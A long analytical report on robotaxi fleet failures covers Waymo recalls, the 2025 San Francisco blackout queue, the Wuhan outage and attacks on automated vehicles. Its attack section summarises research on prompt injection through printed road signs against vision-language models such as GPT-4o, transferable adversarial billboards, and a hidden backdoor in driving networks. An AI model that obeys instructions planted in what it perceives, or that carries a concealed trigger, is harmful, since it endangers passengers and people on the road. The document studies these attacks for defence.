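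On 11 April 2026 a Waymo car in Phoenix drove past signs announcing a ramp closure and entered a construction zone on the freeway. On 19 April the same thing happened five times. Waymo's Field Safety Committee began reviewing the events the next day and restricted freeway driving until the company had improved how the cars identified and responded to freeway closures.

On 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area entered closed lanes in a different way. They were already on the freeway and drove between the cones that separated their lane from the construction. Elliot Slade, a passenger in one of the cars, said it "started freaking out" as the lanes merged, according to The Washington Times (2026). The next day Waymo restricted freeway driving again, this time until it could find the root causes.

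It named two possible causes, either or both of which could apply. The ADS had failed to recognise the construction zone, or it had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. If the ADS did put the other hazards first, this was the school bus problem in a new setting. Software that is good at avoiding hazards and at keeping out of closed lanes can still choose badly when it cannot do both.

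Unlike the school bus passes, the freeway failures came in groups. Roadworks can close a lane for a whole night, and every robotaxi on that route will encounter the same cones while running the same software. Waymo's report does not establish whether all seven cars entered at the same spot. If they did, the cone layout was a common cause of their failures, on a much smaller scale than a power cut.

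Waymo decided on a recall on 8 June and, according to NHTSA, reported it on 12 June. The recall covered 3,871 vehicles, and again an estimated 100% of them had the defect. Waymo began installing the remedy on 16 June, began resuming freeway driving on 25 June and had updated every driverless car by 29 June. The new software was better at recognising construction zones and gave them more weight relative to other hazards. It also slowed the car down whenever the ADS detected that it might be in such a zone, which can reduce the danger even after the car has mistakenly entered one.

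### The November recalls

The problem continued after the remedy. Waymo's cars were involved in eight more incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November, according to Rivers. The next day, a Waymo car came up behind police who were slowing traffic with a rolling roadblock. It tried to overtake them and briefly drove onto the shoulder before the police blocked its way.

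California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways that same week. It called their operation there an "imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars had repeatedly entered active work zones. Waymo then stopped driving on freeways nationwide. On 19 November it filed the two recalls of 4,488 vehicles each.

The June recall covered only cars with Waymo's fifth-generation system, but the closed-lane recall also includes cars with the sixth, so the new hardware evidently did not remove the weakness. Waymo attributes the incidents to unusual circumstances and reports no collisions or injuries, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Waymo was still working on a permanent remedy when it filed the recall. In the meantime, it is keeping the cars off freeways, much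 as it restricted them after the flooded-road failures in the spring.

Waymo had now tried twice to correct how its cars handled closed freeways. The April measures came after cars failed to respond to signs at closed ramps, but the next group of cars entered between cones from a neighbouring lane. The June software dealt with that failure more broadly, yet cars still entered closed lanes in the autumn. The June remedy may have failed in some of the situations it was designed for, or the autumn closures may have looked different from anything Waymo had prepared for, which would fit its reference to unusual circumstances. Road crews arrange cones, signs and vehicles differently at almost every site, so engineers who correct the cases they have seen can't assume they have covered the rest.

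The number of incidents alone does not show whether the cars were getting better or worse. There were six in April, seven in May and 11 between 1 October and 9 November, but the fleet was growing, and Waymo may have been driving many more freeway miles by the autumn. To judge the June remedy, an outsider would need to know how many closures the cars met before and after it, and how many they handled correctly. California did not wait for those figures before acting. Even if the cars were mishandling a smaller share of closures, they were still driving into places where construction workers were on foot.

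The other November recall, which concerns people who direct traffic by hand, followed a collision at an intersection. A Waymo car had been following an officer's directions when something temporarily blocked its view of the officer, and the car then failed to stay stopped. The ADS presumably stopped applying the instruction once the officer was out of view. A human driver would normally remember the officer and wait. As with the school buses, the car had apparently responded correctly at first and then moved off too soon. Waymo finished updating the fleet on 6 November, almost two weeks before it filed the recall.

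## What happens when every vehicle needs help or loses its connection at once?

The cars that passed school buses and entered closed freeway lanes had faults in their driving software. In the San Francisco blackout of 20 December 2025, most of Waymo's cars recognised the dark traffic lights and had a sensible rule for crossing the intersections, but they blocked streets because too many were waiting for answers from the same few people. Three months later, robotaxis in Wuhan stopped, probably because they had lost contact with their operator's servers.

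### From dark signals to stopped cars

A fire at a PG&E substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and the city's emergency managers advised residents to stay home. Waymo (2026) reported to the California Public Utilities Commission, which issues permits for robotaxi services, that 829 of its cars were in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m.

Waymo's ADS treats a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and then cross in turn. In some cases it also sent a remote assistant a request to confirm that it was safe to go. The ADS doesn't wait for a response to most requests, but it did wait when the request was about a dark signal. Responses normally came quickly, so the wait did little harm.

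Waymo says its cars had no notable trouble during the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., requests for help rose well above normal, answers took longer, and some cars waited at junctions, adding to the congestion the outage had already caused. At about 5:55 p.m., Waymo suspended its ride service and stepped up efforts to park the cars or call them back to the depot. By Waymo's count, the fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, so the cars handled most of them.

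Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs San Francisco's Department of Emergency Management, gave a less favourable account at a city hearing on 2 March 2026, saying that problems with the cars began almost immediately. At about 2:20 p.m. the first firefighters to reach the burning substation found a Waymo car blocking traffic. One car doesn't show a fleet-wide backlog, but this happened well before Waymo says the trouble began.

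Waymo's staff told the same hearing that they had not cancelled trips immediately because they wanted passengers to reach their destinations safely. They had also relied on PG&E's estimates of when the power would return, which turned out to be too optimistic, according to The Voice of San Francisco.

### How many cars stopped?

Waymo recorded 1,593 "stoppage events" in the affected area. The Commission defines such an event as a stop of at least 120 seconds in which the car cannot proceed without outside help. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) both wrongly reported this as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. Only 829 cars were in the area, so many must have stopped more than once.

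The figure is also an imperfect measure of the trouble at dark signals. Waymo says it includes stops with other causes, such as a congested merge, and that only a manual review could show whether a car needed help. But the figure leaves out stops shorter than two minutes. Waymo has not disclosed how long the stops lasted, but 1,593 stops of at least two minutes add up to at least 53 hours.

More than 96% of the stops ended when the car drove on by itself. Staff had to retrieve the others. A Waymo spokesperson told KQED there were 62 retrievals, while SFCTA counts at least 63. The total includes cars that had parked out of the way of traffic. When officials asked about these numbers in January, Waymo at first refused to release any of them, citing "trade secret" concerns, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). It published them three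 weeks later.

The backlog may not have been the only cause. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that, in the first days, several experts suspected the outage had knocked out mobile service and cut the cars off from their assistants. A Waymo spokesperson partly supported this, telling The San Francisco Standard in an article that LightSource reposted that the effect on "local connectivity" had delayed some confirmations. In its January filing, Waymo blamed only the volume of requests. Both could have contributed, since a weak connection would slow each exchange and lengthen the queue.

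### Emergency crews and a second queue

The San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency collected the city's own evidence and filed it jointly with the police, fire and emergency management departments. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 separate incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. About a quarter of the reports mention more than one car. Seven reports describe blocked public transport vehicles, one of which was delayed by 41 minutes.

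Waymo cars hindered the fire department in three incidents. At the substation, firefighters had to move a Waymo car to make room for the crews behind them. Later, an ambulance that set out at 5:14 p.m. encountered a disabled Waymo car. City staff called the company at 5:28 and 5:55, and the ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. At 5:32 p.m., the department sent crews to a fire near Grant Avenue, and a Waymo car blocked one of the units. The city had twice messaged robotaxi companies to avoid the area. A dispatcher who called Waymo about the car was still on hold at 5:53.

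Waymo runs a telephone line for such cases. Between about 3 and 8 p.m. the city's emergency dispatchers called it 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on the phone, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The dispatchers were already busy because the blackout had raised 911 calls by about 40%. In the end Mayor Daniel Lurie contacted Waymo's chief executive directly.

The hotline was meant to be the backup when a car got stuck, but the blackout overloaded both the hotline and the remote assistants. This was a common-cause failure, because the event that made the safeguard necessary also made it fail. Dispatchers had also had trouble with the line during an earlier emergency, on 8 June 2025, when they called five times and spent 38 minutes on it without an effective response until the mayor sent a text message. A California law has since set a 30-second limit for reaching a person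 on such a line.

Most of the incident reports came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service. Suspension prevents new trips, but it doesn't remove the cars already on the road. Cars returning to a depot presumably had to cross some of the same dark junctions. Waymo had begun recalling cars at about 3 p.m. because some of its own facilities had also lost power.

SFMTA cautions that the effects of the cars are hard to separate from those of the outage, and that city workers create these records while doing their jobs, not to evaluate robotaxis. The count is therefore probably too low. Waymo knows of emergency workers moving its cars by hand in two cases, while the city documented at least four.

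### Why a queue can fail suddenly

Some accounts of the blackout also misstate the size of Waymo's support staff. KQED reported that the company employs 70 remote operators, but Waymo's figure of 70 counts only those on duty at any one time. Filling 70 posts around the clock with people working 40 hours a week takes nearly 300 employees, before allowing for holidays and illness. Only the staff on duty can work through a queue, though, and fewer than 70 are available for routine questions because the figure includes the team that handles collisions and emergency services.

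A pool of this size can cope easily on most days and still fail in a blackout. As a simplified example, suppose 70 assistants serve 1,000 cars, roughly the number Waymo had in San Francisco at the time, and each request takes 30 seconds. Together the assistants can answer 140 requests a minute. If each car sends one request an hour, they receive about 17 a minute, about 12% of their capacity.

Now suppose that after a power cut each car needs a confirmation after every two minutes of driving. If all the cars kept moving, they would send 500 requests a minute, more than three times what the assistants can handle. The queue would grow, but waiting cars don't send new requests, so it would stop growing once the cars still moving sent requests only as fast as the assistants could answer them.

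At that point, the time between two answers to the same car is the total work of answering every car once, divided among the assistants:

1,000 × 0.5 / 70 = 7.1 minutes

The car drives for two of those minutes and spends the other 5.1 waiting for an answer or receiving one, so it stands still about 72% of the time. At any moment about 720 of the 1,000 cars are stopped in the street, even though none has a mechanical fault and every assistant is working without a break.

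The same calculation for other rates of demand gives these approximate results:

| Driving time before each request | Assistants' capacity in use | Time stopped per request | Share of cars standing still |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 12% | 0.5 minutes | 1% |
| 10 minutes | 68% | 0.5 minutes | 5% |
| 5 minutes | 100% | 2.1 minutes | 30% |
| 2 minutes | 100% | 5.1 minutes | 72% |
| 1 minute | 100% | 6.1 minutes | 86% |

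The assistants reach their limit when each car asks for help about once every 6.6 minutes of driving. Below that rate, cars hardly wait, so a manager who watched only response times would have little warning. A sudden rise in requests is an earlier sign of trouble.

Doubling the number of assistants to 140 would still leave the cars in the two-minute case stopped about 44% of the time, and the operator would need about 200 assistants to prevent a queue. If engineers instead eliminated nine out of ten requests, the original 70 assistants would be busy only about a third of the time.

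The example seems harsher than the real evening, when Waymo's cars crossed more than four dark signals for every recorded stop of two minutes or more. But it also omits two difficulties. The real assistants served other cities too, and a robotaxi that stops at a junction delays the vehicles behind it, including robotaxis that did not need help.

Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, noticed in pictures of the blackout that some robotaxis were blocking others. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, he suggests that sorting and assigning requests poorly could cause longer delays than a staff shortage alone. For example, if an assistant answers the third car in a line before the first, the third car still can't move, and by the time it can, the answer may be out of date. Smith was speculating before Waymo had explained the backlog, but his suggestion fits the explanation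 Waymo later gave.

### What Waymo changed

Waymo's main remedy was to reduce the number of requests. Staff can now mark a region as blacked out, and the cars there receive this information. In a regional outage, the cars "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark traffic lights, according to Chinmay Jain, a product director at Waymo, quoted in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026). Waymo has also set up an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about them, which should let staff act before the queue builds up.

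For keeping the queue short, this is a better solution than simply hiring more assistants. But Waymo had introduced the confirmations as a precaution, and the cars now cross some dark junctions without them. The cars also now all depend on the blackout marking. A wrong answer from one assistant normally misleads one car, but a wrong or late marking could affect every car in the region.

The company also now ranks problems by urgency and gives its hotline staff more training. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that Sam Cooper, who manages Waymo's incident response, admitted that the company "did not perform well" in answering the city's calls and said it now keeps a line open during large events.

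City officials wanted firmer commitments. Cooper told the March hearing that Waymo had improved its ability to add staff in a crisis but could not give numbers. The fire and emergency departments asked Waymo to connect their "avoid the area" messages directly to its software, so that cars would stay away from emergencies without a phone call, but Cooper would not commit to that. Myrna Melgar, who chaired the hearing, later told KQED that Waymo's support was adequate for "the day-to-day" but not for a disaster.

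### When the assistant is wrong

Remote assistants' answers have to be correct as well as prompt. In the Austin school bus case of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop, according to the NTSB's preliminary account. Three other vehicles then drove past the bus. The Waymo car sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" and, after a fourth vehicle had passed, an assistant in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The car then drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out, and the vehicle behind followed, bringing the number that passed the bus to six. No collision occurred, and the NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

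An ADS can reject a path suggested by a human assistant if the car's sensors detect an obstacle on it. In Austin, the car asked about something it was unsure of, so it presumably had little basis for rejecting the answer. Its first decision had been better than those of the human drivers around it, but the assistant's advice led it to make a worse one.

In the report on remote assistance, Markey's office asked whether this assistant held a US driving licence. That may be the wrong question, because the assistant was in Michigan, and only Waymo's overseas assistants, about half of the total, can work with just a local licence. Waymo is the only one of the seven companies to use assistants abroad, which Markey considers a risk to safety and security.

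The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey also compared the companies' latency, the delay in communication between car and assistant. Average one-way delays ranged from 100 to at least 300 milliseconds. Waymo's average was 150 milliseconds to its US centres and 250 to those abroad, while May Mobility's worst case was 500. The report cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but there is no such threshold for remote assistance.

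These delays, such as the tenth of a second between Michigan and the Philippines, hardly matter when a blackout has left a car standing at a junction for several minutes. Jain made a similar point at the San Francisco hearing, saying that the assistants' location had no bearing on what happened. Markey's question, copied in Interiano's reply for Aurora, asked for a more useful figure, the time from a car's request until a person begins to help. That figure would include any time in a queue, whereas the delays in the report appear to cover only the network.

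Markey has asked NHTSA to investigate and is preparing legislation. According to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026), the bill will set standards for the assistants' location and qualifications, for latency and for reporting. The announcement does not mention how many assistants a fleet must have or how quickly it must be able to call in more. Given what happened in San Francisco, that looks like a serious omission, although the reporting rules could at least show how close the companies come to their limits.

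### The Wuhan outage

On the evening of 31 March 2026, Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis began stopping in the middle of roads in Wuhan. Police received the first reports at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin Global. A traffic police officer said in a video that at least 100 cars were affected, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). Some stopped on fast roads, and videos showed other vehicles rear-ending them, but police reported no injuries.

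*Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) includes an interview with Lu Guanggu, a passenger whose car stopped abruptly on an elevated section of Wuhan's Third Ring Road. Customer service did not answer Lu's repeated calls, and the app still showed the trip as active. After about half an hour, an automated message in the car gave the cause as a "network issue". Lu could open the doors but stayed inside because traffic was passing close by. The car left the main carriageway only after its emergency call system responded. The journey, which normally takes 20 minutes, took nearly two hours.

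Another passenger got out much sooner, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). The car drove unevenly from the start and stopped after a turn, and its screen showed a message that help would come within five minutes. After ten minutes the passenger pressed the emergency button and within seconds reached an agent, who said there was a network fault and that the passenger could leave. The support system had therefore not failed completely, though it did not help Lu.

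The police said the suspected cause was a "system failure" and that they were still investigating, which leaves open almost every technical possibility. The company's customer service and the message in Lu's car attributed the problem to the network. Neither was a formal statement from Baidu, and "network" could mean the mobile network, Baidu's servers or the connection between them.

Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, inferred that the cars had probably lost communication with Baidu's central system. Zhu reasoned that when many vehicles stop together, a broken link is a more likely cause than a fault in each car's driving software. This is plausible, and the messages to passengers support it, but a faulty update or a bad command from a central server could also stop many cars at once. If Apollo Go still had about 1,000 cars in Wuhan, only about a tenth of them are known to have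 stopped. The others may have been parked or connected through a different part of the network.

Later commentary has treated the inference as fact. 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), published in July, attributes the outage to a lost connection with the cloud platform, which triggered a strategy of stopping on the spot, but it cites no official finding. Wuhan's transport bureau promised on 2 April to publish the results of its investigation, but by 5 September, after a limited service had resumed in the suburbs, Apollo Go still hadn't disclosed the cause, according to FintecDaily. *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (San Vicente, 2026) reports that China had also held back robotaxi authorisations for several months.

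Any company with a confirmation procedure can learn from Waymo's incomplete explanation to check what happens when every car uses that procedure at once. But other companies cannot draw a comparable lesson from Wuhan until they know which part of Apollo Go's system failed and why the cars responded by stopping in traffic.

### Is a stopped car in a traffic lane safe?

J3016, the SAE standard for the levels of automation, defines the minimal risk condition that a Level 4 car must be able to reach. Smith has argued for four years that the definition needs a minimum standard that a stop must meet to count. Without one, a car could satisfy the requirement by braking wherever it was, even in the middle of a junction.

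Smith classifies a car by what it does while it waits for remote assistance. If it keeps moving safely or reaches a genuine minimal risk condition, it belongs at Level 4. If it pauses in an active lane "in a way that a human driver would not", Smith thinks Level 3 arguably fits better. A Level 3 system drives itself but relies on a person to take over when alerted. Smith therefore sees the jams in San Francisco as a reason to question the Level 4 label on Waymo's cars, as well as the size of its support staff.

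Waymo (2024) describes the role of its assistants differently, saying that the ADS remains in control while it waits for their answer. After the blackout, the company said that its cars had confidently recognised dark traffic signals in most cases, and that the event raised no safety or reliability issue for the Commission to address in its new rules.

Waymo later said that its cars waited at the dark signals until an assistant answered. The 2024 description therefore does not fit those cases, though it may well be accurate for most requests. 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself, but the Commission counts a stop only if the car could not proceed without outside help, so many of those cars presumably drove on because a person had finally replied.

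Stopping on the spot can be reasonable when a car has lost a vital sensor or cannot steer properly, because trying to reach the kerb could be more dangerous. A human driver whose engine has failed may also have to stop in a traffic lane. An industry source cited by FintecDaily defended the Wuhan stops on similar grounds, as a safety check working as intended. Smith's comparison with a human driver allows for such cases, but it would not justify stopping a car whose sensors and steering work and which is only waiting for permission.

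Most of the stopped cars in San Francisco were of that kind. Whether the same was true in Wuhan depends on the cause, which is unknown. But Lu's car eventually left the main carriageway, which suggests it could still drive. If it had only lost its connection, it should have been able to pull over without help. Zhu also said the cars should ideally have pulled over.

Other companies' promises on this point are not very specific. Interiano wrote that if an assistant does not respond, an Aurora truck will carry out a safe manoeuvre, "such as pulling safely off the freeway". In the same set of letters, Motional promised that its vehicles would move to or maintain a safe position when the connection fails, and Nuro promised only that the vehicle would come to a safe state. Neither company ruled out stopping in a live lane.

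A proposed Chinese standard is more direct. The draft, completed in June 2026, would require an ADS with a poor connection or no remote assistance to handle the situation with its onboard system, according to 凤凰网科技. That would prevent an operator from using remote staff as the only fallback. The standard might still allow a vehicle to stop in a traffic lane, depending on what counts as a reasonable response.

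Even a strict minimum standard would not solve the whole problem for a fleet. One car stopped at the kerb is out of the way, but several hundred could fill a district's kerbs and leave no room for fire engines. J3016 classifies the automation of individual vehicles, so a city also needs to know where all the cars would go.

### Robotaxis in an evacuation

Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal vehicle safety regulator, told Axios that the San Francisco blackout was "not an edge case", since California often loses power. A blackout is also a fairly mild test, because most people can stay at home. Koopman, a specialist in the safety of automated vehicles, told Fortune that the event was a failure of operational management rather than of the cars' software, and asked what would have happened in an earthquake. An earthquake could cut power and mobile networks at once, block roads and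 start fires, while residents try to leave and emergency crews try to get in.

Smith and Matthew Wansley, another law professor, had already called for emergency planning that covers this combination of problems, including sudden changes in road conditions, lost communications, overloaded assistants and retrieval crews, and roads blocked by automated vehicles. A federal advisory committee made similar recommendations in late 2024 and asked for an analysis of how transport systems would handle evacuations. The US Department of Transportation has since disbanded the committee.

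Smith and Wansley also list mass dependence on automated vehicles. If people give up their cars because robotaxis are cheap and convenient, they will need robotaxis to evacuate. An operator that suspends its service to clear the roads, as Waymo did in San Francisco, would then leave them without transport. SFMTA's emergency centre is responsible for helping people who cannot evacuate by themselves, so the city would have to find buses for these passengers during the emergency. But if the operator continues its service, a fleet that is short of assistants may block the evacuation route. A plan has to settle in advance whether the service will continue.

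San Francisco has asked the state to require such plans from every operator. It wants companies to show how they would quickly move their cars off evacuation routes and out of the way of emergency vehicles. Companies would also have to consult local agencies and test the plans in joint exercises, on the road if a city requests it. The requirements would grow with the size of the fleet. The city also wants data on the number, duration and location of stoppages so that it can judge, for example, whether a depot is too close to a fire station. Koopman has proposed that Waymo hold mock disaster drills at its test sites and invite city officials.

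The case for exercises became stronger on 4 July 2026, when crowds left the Presidio, a large park in San Francisco, after the holiday fireworks. Dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in the traffic, and some ran out of power and needed a tow, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). No injuries were reported. The incident did not test the blackout remedy, since the cause was a traffic jam rather than dark signals. It was closer to a small evacuation, with many people leaving one place at once, and it showed another way cars can fail together, because a long jam can drain the batteries of every electric car caught in it.

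The city had known the date and place of the fireworks well in advance, but it would not have that warning before an earthquake. Less than two weeks later, Lurie asked California's transportation secretary for statewide standards on how robotaxis operate during emergencies and major events, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026).

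## How can an outsider exploit a weakness across a fleet?

Nobody intended to stop the robotaxis in the San Francisco blackout or the Presidio traffic jam, but someone could stop a fleet deliberately. An outsider who can show a car false information, send it orders or alter its software can make it dangerous without giving it a hostile goal, because the ADS will do its ordinary job with bad instructions.

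The possible harm depends largely on how many vehicles an attack can reach. Some attacks affect a single vehicle, and others affect every vehicle that passes a certain place. Those that reach the most vehicles go through a server or update channel that the whole fleet shares. Reaching more vehicles usually requires more privileged access, though a prank in 2025 showed that it doesn't always.

### The Jeep takeover of 2015

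In July 2015 security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took control of a Jeep Cherokee over the internet while Andy Greenberg, a Wired journalist, was driving it on a highway in St. Louis. Greenberg had agreed to the experiment without knowing what they would do. From Miller's house, about ten miles away, they switched on the wipers and the radio and then disabled the transmission, so the Jeep slowed to a crawl in traffic. Later, in a car park, they disabled the brakes and the Jeep slid into a ditch.

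Miller and Valasek hacked the car through its entertainment system, which had a mobile connection, and from there reached the internal network that carries commands to the engine and brakes. The work took many months, but they did not need to touch the car they attacked. They estimated that as many as 471,000 vehicles on the road had the same weakness.

Within days Fiat Chrysler recalled about 1.4 million vehicles. The mobile carrier quickly protected the cars by blocking the attack inside its network, but owners had to install the software fix from a USB stick or visit a dealer. Robotaxi operators avoid this delay by updating their cars over the air, but an attacker who controlled the update channel could reach the same cars just as quickly.

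### One vehicle on the spot

An outsider can disable an empty robotaxi by putting a traffic cone on it. The car has no driver to remove the cone, so it has to wait for somebody else to do it. In July 2023 the activist group Safe Street Rebel encouraged people to use this tactic on Waymo and Cruise cars in San Francisco, according to Fortune (2023). California was then considering whether to let both companies expand. The tactic worked on commercial robotaxis and took no technical skill, but each cone stopped only one car.

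A far more elaborate attack could take a passenger to the wrong place. *Beyond Crash* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes JackZebra, in which the attacker drives ahead of the victim with a screen on the back of the car. The screen shows patterns designed to make the victim's driving model steer left, steer right or go straight. A rear-facing camera films the response, and a program changes the pattern if the victim strays from the attacker's route.

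Sun and colleagues tested this attack in a simulator on 39 routes, against two research models that drive mainly by camera. With each model, the attack brought the victim's car to the attacker's destination on 34 of the 39 routes. It succeeded in 25 of 26 attempts on routes with one intersection and in 20 of 26 on routes with three, where the lead car had to keep control for longer. In a comparison of traffic violations, the diverted cars ran no red lights but failed to stop properly at two of five stop signs, and a passenger who didn't know the city might not notice anything wrong.

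The attacker needs a copy of the victim's driving model or a similar one, and has to keep the lead car in front of the victim, which traffic lights and narrow roads sometimes prevented. Sun and colleagues tested the attack on one route in 14 combinations of weather and light, and it failed in two with heavy rain and one with a low sun. They also tested a defensive filter that smooths suspicious patterns in the camera image, which reduced the successes from 13 in 14 attempts to nine. That drop overstates the filter's benefit, because in four of the five failures the victim had already followed 98–99% of the false route before it drifted away.

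The only physical test used small model cars indoors, with a phone as the screen. The patterns made the targeted car steer left and right, although it was programmed to drive straight. Sun and colleagues did not test a commercial robotaxi. Waymo's cars also have lidar, radar and a stored map, any of which might contradict what the camera shows. This should make such an attack harder, but how much harder is unknown.

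### Every vehicle that passes a place

In the accident that Arnold and Toner imagined, taxis braked for a face on a poster because their software mistook it for a pedestrian. Somebody could also put up a misleading poster deliberately. An attacker has more opportunity if a car uses a vision-language model, which interprets images and produces text. Such a model can read an unfamiliar road sign, but it may also follow instructions on a sign that a stranger has put up.

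Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues tested this with printed commands in *CHAI* (2025). Their attacker cannot touch the vehicle or see inside the model, but knows the model's task and instructions and can test signs on it beforehand. A plain command often fails, so a program first searches for wording and an appearance that work from many viewpoints.

The tests covered two models from 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o and the open model InternVL. One test used driving images that had not been used to design the signs. In another, a small robot car faced an obstacle and should have stopped, but the sign was meant to make it proceed. The table gives the share of cases in which the model issued the command the attacker wanted.

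| Test | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, with sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, with sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New driving images | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Robot car, sign on the obstacle | 4.3% | 87.8% | 17.4% | 54.3% |
| Robot car, sign at the side | 4.3% | 92.5% | 17.4% | 42.1% |

In one of its explanations, GPT-4o wrote that moving forward could cause a collision, but it told the car to proceed because the sign suggested that this was safe. Burbano and colleagues attribute the attack's higher success rates against GPT-4o to the model's better reading, an ability that should also help a car understand roadworks. InternVL was less affected by the signs, but it was a worse driver, giving the attacker's command for a third of the driving images even when there was no sign.

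Burbano and colleagues did not test a commercial robotaxi either. For the robot-car results, they counted the commands the model gave for photographs from the car's camera, not collisions. In a full driving system, a separate collision check might apply the brakes. Newer models may respond differently. The risk to a real fleet depends on whether its software lets such a model make driving decisions.

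A roadside sign is more useful to an attacker if it works on cars from different companies. In *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2025) examined this with three openly available driving models in a simulator. They placed misleading patterns on a bus shelter near a crosswalk, meant to make a car keep going towards a pedestrian, and on a highway billboard, meant to make it turn towards a concrete barrier.

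Patterns made for one model kept 73–91% of their effectiveness on the others. They also influenced 65–79% of the video frames in the critical seconds, so a car could not wait for a brief error to pass. The two models with similar image-processing components were especially likely to share weaknesses. This resembles Knight and Leveson's experiment, in which separately written programs failed on the same inputs. A city with two robotaxi companies may have less protection than it seems if both use similar vision components. But each simulated car had only one camera, so the result may not apply to cars with lidar and radar.

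### Fifty Waymos on a dead-end street

One evening in July 2025, a software engineer named Riley Walz brought about 50 people to a dead-end street in San Francisco, where they all ordered Waymos at the same time. Nobody got in. The cars left after about ten minutes, and Waymo charged each person a $5 no-show fee, according to Walz's account in The Independent. KFI AM 640's *Tech Prankster Sends 50 Waymo Cars to San Francisco Dead End* (2025) reports that Waymo then disabled rides within two blocks until the next morning.

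Walz announced the prank in October as the "world's first" Waymo DDoS (SFist, 2025). In a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack, many computers send a server more requests than it can handle. Here the requests brought cars to a street, and the whole group paid only about $250 in fees.

The prank affected commercial robotaxis without any hacking. Each order was ordinary, and the trouble came from sending so many cars to one place. The cars left fairly quickly, but they could have done harm by blocking a street that an ambulance needed. An operator can limit how many cars it sends to one street, though the limit must allow for concerts and other events that draw many riders. Waymo's response stopped further orders, but it presumably also cut off service to people who lived nearby.

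*A San Francisco 'tech prankster' got 50 Waymos* (Hong, 2026) connects the prank to an argument by Louay Abdelkader, a product manager at QNX, that lawmakers should consider cybersecurity as basic as airbags and require it before a serious attack happens. US law did not require airbags in every new car until 1998, roughly 30 years after their invention. Abdelkader also told Hong that AI now helps attackers find weaknesses and develop attacks much faster, which leaves lawmakers less time to act.

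QNX supplies software for vehicles, so it has a commercial interest in this argument. Some requirements already exist, including UN vehicle cybersecurity rules and California's conditions for driverless cars. Abdelkader is probably right that protection is cheaper to build in from the start, but the prank is a poor example, because secure software would have accepted all 50 orders, which came from real customers using the app normally.

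The airbag comparison is also imperfect because an airbag reduces injuries whatever caused the crash, while much of cybersecurity tries to prevent break-ins. A closer equivalent to an airbag would be a limit inside the car that still works after an attacker has broken into the company's servers.

### Every vehicle through a shared system

An attacker who gained control of an operator's servers could do much more than Walz did. Depending on the server, they might send cars to the wrong places, give them false road information or order them to stop. For example, falsely marking a region as blacked out could make Waymo's cars there skip their confirmation requests at dark junctions. Control of the update channel could be even worse, because the attacker might replace the driving software.

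Remote assistance is another possible route. At a Senate hearing, Markey said that the system had "tremendous cybersecurity vulnerabilities". Waymo's safety chief, Mauricio Peña, replied that nobody can "hack into it, connect to it, and drive it remotely", according to SecureWorld's *Waymo Robotaxi 'Guidance' Operators Raise Security, Safety Concerns*. An attacker who can't steer a car can't drive it into a crowd, but could still give it dangerous advice. In Austin, an assistant's honest mistake led a stopped car to pass a school bus, and somebody who took over an assistant's account could give the same wrong answer deliberately. This would normally mislead one car at a time, unless the attacker controlled the system that distributes the answers.

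An attacker could also corrupt the driving model before the operator installs it. *VillainNet* (Oygenblik, Vemulapalli et al., 2025) studies this attack on SuperNets, models that contain many smaller networks and switch between them as conditions change. A car might use a slower, more accurate network when driving slowly in a storm and a faster one on a clear day. The attacker trains the model to misread images that contain a certain mark, but only when one chosen network is active. A safety test of the other networks would find almost no sign of the attack.

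The attack worked about 99% of the time. A defender had to test 66 of the smaller networks on average to find it, and up to 250 for the most narrowly targeted versions. In a conventional poisoned SuperNet, nearly any network a defender tested would reveal the problem. The attacker needs privileged access, for example as an insider, through malware on the training computers, or by tampering with a model the company obtains from elsewhere. Every car that received the corrupted model would carry the hidden flaw, but would make the mistake only when it used the targeted network and saw the mark.

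Georgia Tech's *Researchers Warn AI 'Blind Spot' Could Allow Attackers to Hijack Self-Driving Vehicles* describes attackers taking control of a taxi and holding its passengers hostage, which goes much further than the experiments. Oygenblik and colleagues tested image classifiers on small everyday pictures and pictures of traffic signs. They did not test a complete driving system or a commercial robotaxi. A misread sign could be dangerous, but it does not give an attacker control of the steering. The announcement also compares detection to finding one straw among 10 quintillion, which exaggerates the difficulty if 66 tests are enough on average.

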